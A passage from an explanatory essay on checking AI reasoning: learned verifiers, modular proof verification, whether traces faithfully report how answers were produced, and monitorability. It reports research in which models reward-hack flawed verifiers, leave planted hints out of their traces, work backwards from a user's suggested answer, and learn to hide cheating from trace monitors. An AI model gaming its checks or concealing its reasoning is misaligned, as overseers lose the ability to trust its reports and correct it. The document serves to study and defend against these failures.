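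| 1% | 5% | 53% |
| 20% | 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 1% | 88% |

A verifier can reject twenty times as many correct steps with little harm beyond requiring more attempts, but accepting fewer incorrect steps helps a great deal. Balcan and colleagues give the same reason for treating the two mistakes differently, which is that the model builds on any incorrect step the verifier accepts.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a verifier that misreads a piece of notation once will probably misread it every time, and a model may keep proposing the same wrong step.

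The theorems in *Verify to Amplify* don't need independence, but they make other assumptions:

- The verifier is learned from a class of candidates that includes a perfect one.
- During training, an expert can say whether any given step is correct.
- On a share γ of problems, the model has at least some fixed chance α of writing a correct next step after any correct beginning.

Under these assumptions, Balcan and colleagues show how to train a verifier and combine it with the model into a system that outputs either a trace or "I don't know". With high probability, training produces a system whose chance of outputting an incorrect trace is at most ε_s, which depends on how many soundness mistakes the learning method can make and is zero if it makes none. The chance of "I don't know" is at most (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ, where ε_c depends on completeness mistakes and δ is a small allowance for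 bad luck. The model can be quite weak because it gets many attempts at each step. If α is 0.1 and δ is 1%, the method allows 86 attempts at each step of a 50-step trace.

A verifier that must never accept a wrong trace can make many mistakes while it learns. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 possible traces is wrong and the learner doesn't know which. To avoid accepting it, the learner has to reject every trace whose label it hasn't seen, so it may make 1,023 completeness mistakes, which are rejections of correct traces. If we allow it one soundness mistake, which is accepting a wrong trace, it can accept everything until it makes that mistake, and it will make no others. Balcan and colleagues define a quantity that gives the smallest worst-case number of mistakes for any number of soundness mistakes allowed.

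The verifier also needs to learn from traces shaped by its own mistakes. After it wrongly rejects a step, a model may make errors that it never makes with a perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where a verifier trained only on records of a perfect one must either reject many correct steps or accept far more incorrect ones than a verifier trained interactively.

The assumption of a perfect candidate seems hard to satisfy outside mathematics. A step counts as correct here if the expert says it is, and experts may disagree about whether monthly brake inspections amount to reasonable care. The model must also stay fixed. It can react to the verifier's feedback while working on a problem, but the theorems don't cover a model that someone later trains against the verifier.

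### Dividing a proof into modules

If models judge inferences better in isolation, dividing a long argument into pieces should help. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematical proofs. In its format, a proof is a sequence of modules, each of which states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion in ordinary language. A module may use the conclusions of other modules, as long as the dependencies are not circular. It can also inherit assumptions from a larger section, such as "let *S* be a vector space".

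The method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules. It can then compare the result with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the premises and conclusions of any modules it uses, which it takes as correct.
3. Another call to the model, the calibrator, reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, following instructions on how strict to be. Without this stage, a typo could sink a proof.
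4. The whole process runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

One of their examples is a faulty solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution proves that a set *S* can't contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. A later lemma wrongly treats this as proof that all the nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. A reader of the original solution has to remember the earlier result exactly, but the modular version places it beside the proof that misuses it, and there the verifier caught the error.

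Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular method with asking the same model to find errors in the original text. One test used *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of AI-written solutions to competition problems in which mathematicians with PhD-level training labelled every step. With eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

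Research mathematics was harder. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the modular method found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. Some of these unmatched objections may be right, since the authors may not have noticed or reported every mistake. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. Those tests used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. GPT-5.5 then checked 16 AI-written proofs of research problems in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of them and the ordinary method found 54%. About three-quarters of each method's objections matched an error the referees had reported.

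More runs raised the modular method's detection rate only to 71%. If each run had missed errors independently, two runs would have found about 88%. The runs evidently tended to miss the same errors, perhaps because some are harder to see. They also used the same modular version of the proof, so a mistake in the rewriting would have affected them all.

The format may help a human auditor even if the model's verdict is wrong, because a person can check a single module without reading the whole proof. But a language model wrote the modules and, like the translators that turn prose into logic, it may have repaired a mistake without flagging it. The repair stage in step 1 reduces that risk but does not remove it.

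### Training a model to satisfy the verifier

Unlike acceptance by a kernel, acceptance by a learned verifier is only statistical evidence. If a verifier catches 90% of the errors in one collection of traces, we can expect it to catch a similar share in similar traces. But training a model to score well with the verifier changes the traces and rewards errors the verifier misses. Models have also exploited bugs in proof-checking software, but a programmer can fix those bugs because the rules of the logic define what the software should do, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for judging prose.

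Developers already use model graders in training. *QED-Nano* (2026), for example, describes using a grading model's rewards to train a small model to write proofs. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that scoring individual steps can make cheating easier than scoring final answers, because a model can add long but empty steps.

The damage is usually hard to measure, because without a reliable checker nobody knows the true scores. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true scores. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the agent's role, and a model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the program can work out exactly which features matter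 and give each explanation a true score.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers. One checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite more features, and one explanation from late in training listed eight when only three mattered. On 96 test cases, the flawed verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

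This verifier did some damage in all ten replications, though the amount varied and was statistically clear in only seven. Random errors, by contrast, mostly weakened the training signal, and a language model acting as judge did no harm. The verifiers that the model exploited gave too much credit for something it could easily do more of. In Balcan and colleagues' terms, a tendency towards soundness mistakes is the danger here as well.

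Language-model judges have done worse elsewhere. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge graded answers against a list of requirements. During training, the model increasingly claimed to have met the requirements even when the required derivation was missing. The researchers used keywords to find these claims, then had a model regrade the answers and told it not to give credit for the claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

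In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small judge scored solutions to school mathematics problems. Although the judge was given the right answers, the model being trained learned to raise its scores by adding brackets and HTML tags. Its accuracy peaked early while its scores kept rising. Limiting how far training could move the model from its starting point reduced the problem, as did gradient regularization.

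How a verifier is trained may also affect how soon a model starts exploiting it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a process reward model trained on human labels with one trained without them. A model trained against the unsupervised verifier took substantially longer to start exploiting it than one trained against the supervised verifier. When the researchers used the ordinary supervised method to train a third verifier on labels from the unsupervised one, the most trivial cheating disappeared. This suggests that the model had been exploiting patterns in the human labels.

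Using several verifiers, like using several kernels, helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work which found that combining reward models reduces this kind of cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Verifiers from different developers might share fewer mistakes.

Structured prose should make persuasive errors harder to hide, since each module has to state what it assumes and what it proves. Barkallah and colleagues propose using their method as a training reward, but they tested it only on proofs not optimized against it. A model trained this way might learn to write modules that look complete on their own. *OPD Before RL* describes a simpler structure, in which the judge has to quote the text that meets each requirement and a further check confirms the quoted lines. This prevents a response from earning credit by merely claiming to have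 given a derivation, but a bad derivation might still earn credit.

A few known answers can also prevent training from going wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an evaluator's yes-or-no judgements of its solutions. After long training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, and its traces became formulaic and detached from the problems. Giving the evaluator the right answers to just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. This protects accuracy, but an answer key doesn't show whether the steps are valid.

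## Whether a trace reports what produced the answer

Suppose two models answer the earlier car park question with the same correct working, in which three hours at £3 an hour comes to £9. The first model reached its answer this way. The second took £9 from a remark by the user and would have written equally tidy working for £12 if the user had mentioned that instead.

The first trace is faithful and the second is not, but their text is identical, so a checker that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. This applies to kernels, solvers and learned verifiers, and making them more accurate won't help. Similarly, the Logic Theorist's proof of 2.55 would have looked the same after a longer search.

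An invalid trace, on the other hand, can accurately record a mistake that the model really made.

To find out whether a trace is faithful, researchers need evidence from outside it. They can change the prompt or the trace and see what happens to the answer, or they can measure what goes on inside the model.

### Thinking aloud

In 1958, in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed treating a program as a theory of human thinking and testing it against people's behaviour, including what people say when they solve problems aloud. They later compared a run of the General Problem Solver, the Logic Theorist's successor, with the remarks of a student working on the same logic problem. Finished proofs, including the Logic Theorist's, would have been little use for this, because a program and a student can reach the same proof by very different routes.

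Psychologists disagreed about how far to trust such remarks. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980, in *Verbal Reports as Data*, that a report's reliability depends on its timing and on the question asked. People who speak while solving a problem can report what they are attending to at that moment, but people asked to explain a choice afterwards may have to guess at the reason, and a sincere guess can be wrong.

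A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud because the model writes it before the answer. But a person thinking aloud is trying to report their thoughts, while training that rewards right answers rewards any text that leads to a right answer, so we can't assume that Ericsson and Simon's defence of think-aloud reports extends to language models. The stocking experiment is easier to adapt, since a researcher can add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it.

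### Planted hints

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some prompts included worked examples in which the right option was always (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. Accuracy over 13 tasks fell by as much as 36%. Turpin's team read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

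Those models had no special training in reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two that did, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) presents the study to a general audience. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

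Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option. Each kind of hint gets its own run, and all of them point to the same option.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the model.
4. For those cases only, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the trace and judges whether it depends on the hint.

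A second method first searches the trace for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes". If it finds none, three other language models vote. The table gives the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the hint, according to each method:

| What the hint said | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
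| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth kind of hint moved the target option to position (A) without adding any text. It changed few answers, and Young left it out of this comparison.

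Overall, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was not clearly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Chen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed since the first study.

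An acknowledgement rate depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model. For the professor's hint, the phrase search and the judge must have disagreed on at least 43% of the traces. A trace might mention the professor's opinion, set it aside, and argue for the same option for other reasons. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a judge asked whether the argument depends on the hint might not. The mention would probably help an auditor either way, since it shows where to look.

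A model can leave something out of its trace without trying to hide it. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, some with hints. Its traces acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps the model comments on a hint mainly when something about it seems wrong, much as a person might.

These experiments can detect an omission only because the researchers planted the hint and have a run without it. An auditor with a single trace from real work has no known hint and no second run to compare. If the auditor suspects a particular influence, such as the user's remark about £9, they can delete it and run the question again. This test is good and easy to run, but the auditor has to guess what to delete.

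### Whether the answer needs the trace

Researchers can also edit the trace instead of the prompt. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests that Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Ask for the answer before the model has written any reasoning. If it is the same as the answer with reasoning, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
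- Insert a mistake. If the answer doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on that step, although the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.
- Reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, something other than the stated argument was affecting it.
- Replace the trace with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content of the trace wasn't needed.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors to test whether a wrong step constrains what the model writes next. Its main result is that the role of the trace depends on the difficulty of the task.

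Dependence on the trace isn't the same as faithfulness. The second car park model got £9 from the user, but if someone changed the rate in its trace from £3 to £4, it might well go on to write £12. The test would correctly show that the text affects the answer, but not that the user's remark had shaped the text. Conversely, a model might do the calculation internally by the ordinary method and then write that method down. The trace would then describe the calculation correctly, even though the answer didn't depend on it.

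### How a model adds 36 and 59

A more direct approach is to compare what a model writes with the computation inside it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how patterns of internal activity influence one another as the model produces an answer, then tested some of these influences by suppressing patterns and seeing what changed.

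When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

A proof checker would accept the school method, since every step is correct and the steps lead to 95, but the model didn't use that method. Because the model gave its explanation after the answer, this case is closer to the shoppers explaining their choice than to someone thinking aloud. By itself, it provides little evidence about traces that models write before they answer.

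In another of their examples, the model does write its working before the answer. The user asks for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and adds that they got 4 by hand. The model writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and gets 4. The cosine is actually about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so the right answer is 3. The internal activity showed the model working backwards from the user's 4 to find a cosine that would produce it. This is the same case as the second car park model, but with measurements. Checking the working with a calculator would show that the cosine is wrong, but not that the model derived it from the user's answer.

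These are case studies of one older model. The tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers said it gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the case studies show that a model's fluent written working can differ from its computation in a way no reader could detect.

### Google's training accident

Training can make traces less faithful. In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which this had happened by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking had also reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

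The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of reward hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

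An auditor who tracked cheating by searching the traces for those words would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. As a rough illustration, suppose the 26% is the increase in the number of hacks. Then for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed about constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was not used for any production model, and Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

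This makes sense because a model can avoid such a penalty by not cheating or by not writing about the cheating, and the second is often the smaller change, especially if cheating still earns a reward.

Developers can get a similar result without penalizing any particular words. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common addition that discourages the model from drifting far from its original outputs. The models in these runs still learned to cheat, but their traces described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Presumably the original model would have written similar text, so keeping it did not increase the penalty.

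Rewarding only the outcome doesn't guarantee faithful traces either. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also trained models on tasks where a hint let them cheat. The models learned to use the hints more often, but fewer than 2% of their traces reported this.

### What reaches the user

Most people who use a model don't see its full trace. Young searched the traces and the final answers for keywords related to the hints. On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such a keyword, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

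Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked for exactly one option, which left no room for reasons. Either way, the answer may not mention an influence that the trace states openly.

A summary of a trace may leave out the one sentence that mentions a hint, and it can also add things. On Google's developer forum, in the thread *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude*, users complain of summaries with remarks like "I feel a bit overqualified". One says the remarks appear only in the summaries, not in the raw thoughts. This is only an anecdote, but readers who have only the summary can't tell which remarks came from the trace. If they check the steps in a summary, they are checking an argument that another model may have tidied up.

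### Readings from inside the model

Researchers have tried to get further evidence from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Activations aren't limited to what the model writes, so they could reveal something that a trace omits.

The need to check whether a trace reports what produced the answer is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model needs to write out fewer steps, more of its reasoning can be missing from the trace.

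One method translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation, the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method's descriptions indicated that the model took some situations to be tests, although it hadn't said so. Other techniques supported these findings.

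The rebuilding step is a much weaker check than a kernel's. A close match shows that the description carries information about the activation, but the description can still contain false statements. Suppose the first copy wrote "the user is a doctor" whenever a conversation was about medicine. The second copy could learn that the phrase stood for a medical conversation and rebuild the activation well, even if the user was a patient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they find that the descriptions become more informative during training. Because a language model writes these descriptions too, an auditor has to ask whether they are faithful, just as with a reasoning trace.

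Other tools give simpler readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their tests it revealed the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. A probe is even narrower because it looks for one particular signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it quickly enough for use at scale. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. A probe that works on known kinds of cheating may miss new ones.

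None of this gives a full account of how a model reached an answer. That goal proved difficult, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from it to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

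Internal readings are most useful to an auditor when they disagree with the trace. If a trace describes honest work and a probe signals cheating, somebody should investigate. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the trace and the probe may both miss the same problem. The readings could also become less reliable if developers trained models to produce reassuring ones, as the traces did in Google's run.

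### What a well-typed trace certifies

In *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, Perrier (2025) writes that if a program can convert a trace into a well-typed proof, the result is a strong certificate of the trace's "computational faithfulness". This seems to contradict the argument about the two car park models.

The idea comes from the Curry–Howard correspondence between proofs and typed programs, which also underlies Automath and Lean. In Perrier's experiments, GPT-5 wrote short programs for school mathematics problems. A checker tested each operation and its units, then looked for a path from the premises to the answer.

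One problem asks how many raspberries are on a bush with 6 clusters of 20 and 67 more scattered around it. The program multiplies 6 by 20, adds 67 and gets 187. It labels all three numbers as counts, so the units are consistent. But they would also be consistent if the program added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93. That incorrect program would still have a path from the premises to the answer, and nothing in the published rules seems to exclude it.

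The comparison with Lean fails here. In Lean, the type of a proof is the theorem itself, so anything of that type proves the theorem. In Perrier's system, the type specifies only that the result is a count of things, so 93 and 187 both fit it.

The thresholds are also loose. Even the strict certificate requires only 80% of the rule applications to meet their conditions and 80% of the operations to have consistent units, whereas a proof checker rejects a derivation for one bad step.

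The certificate works well as a filter for right answers. Of the 514 runs that earned the strict version, 471 (91.6%) had the right answer and 43 had a wrong one. Of the runs that failed it, 42.4% had the right answer.

The main evidence for faithfulness is a comparison between the programs and the model's prose reasoning. Every operation matched a line of the prose in 43% of cases, at least half but not all did in 38%, and fewer than half did in the remaining 19%. But the same model wrote both, so agreement between them shows consistency and not much else. Perrier concedes that the traces in the experiments need not be what drives the model.

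A stricter type system would fix the raspberry problem, but it would not make the certificate any more faithful. If the user had added "I think it's 187" and the model had worked backwards from that, it could have written the same program. Perrier suggests applying the approach to a model's internal activity in future. That would test faithfulness, provided that someone could first establish what the activity means.

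### Whether the origin matters

If someone only wants to know whether a conclusion is true, and its derivation has been checked, it doesn't matter where the derivation came from. Nobody needs to know what went on inside the agents that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to accept the proof. A driver who follows the working to £9 can pay £9, whichever model wrote it. Rejecting the working because the model had copied the answer would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

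This argument is strong, but it depends on a reliable checker and a correct statement of what was proved. The Collatz "disproof" passed two kernels. A proof from a system trained to pass the kernel therefore deserves extra suspicion and should be checked further, for example with a second proof assistant. Once it has passed enough independent checks, it again doesn't matter who or what produced it.

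People who oversee AI systems often also want to know what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far we can tell these things. The primer mainly covers agents that use tools, write and run code, and may work in settings such as critical infrastructure. An overseer has to notice if an agent makes a mistake, attempts something unauthorized or pursues a strategy that nobody approved.

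Both car park models correctly answer £9, but only the second agrees when another user later suggests £12. Checking a proof that £9 is correct can confirm the parking charge, but it provides no evidence about what the model will do next.

Where a sound test exists, checking every future answer as well would keep a model's motives from doing much harm. This is reasonable for theorems, and perhaps for some software, where a specification defines what counts as correct. No such test exists for most advice or most of what agents do. Checking also misses harm by omission. If a model finds several security flaws but doesn't report the worst one, every statement in its report may be true and every step valid.

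How much it matters whether a trace reports what produced the answer depends on how much of the work someone can check without knowing that. It would therefore be a mistake to require faithfulness everywhere or to treat it as always optional.

An overseer can also use traces that are only sometimes faithful. Young attributes this view to Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, who argued that a trace can be informative for monitoring without mirroring the computation exactly. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, prints the trace of a frontier model that was supposed to fix a small code repository, from which the researchers discovered that the model was reward hacking. A trace that reveals a hack is good evidence of it even if other traces leave things out. When a trace mentions no hack, that is much weaker evidence of good conduct, and in Google's run more than a third of the reward hacks ended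 up unmentioned in the traces.
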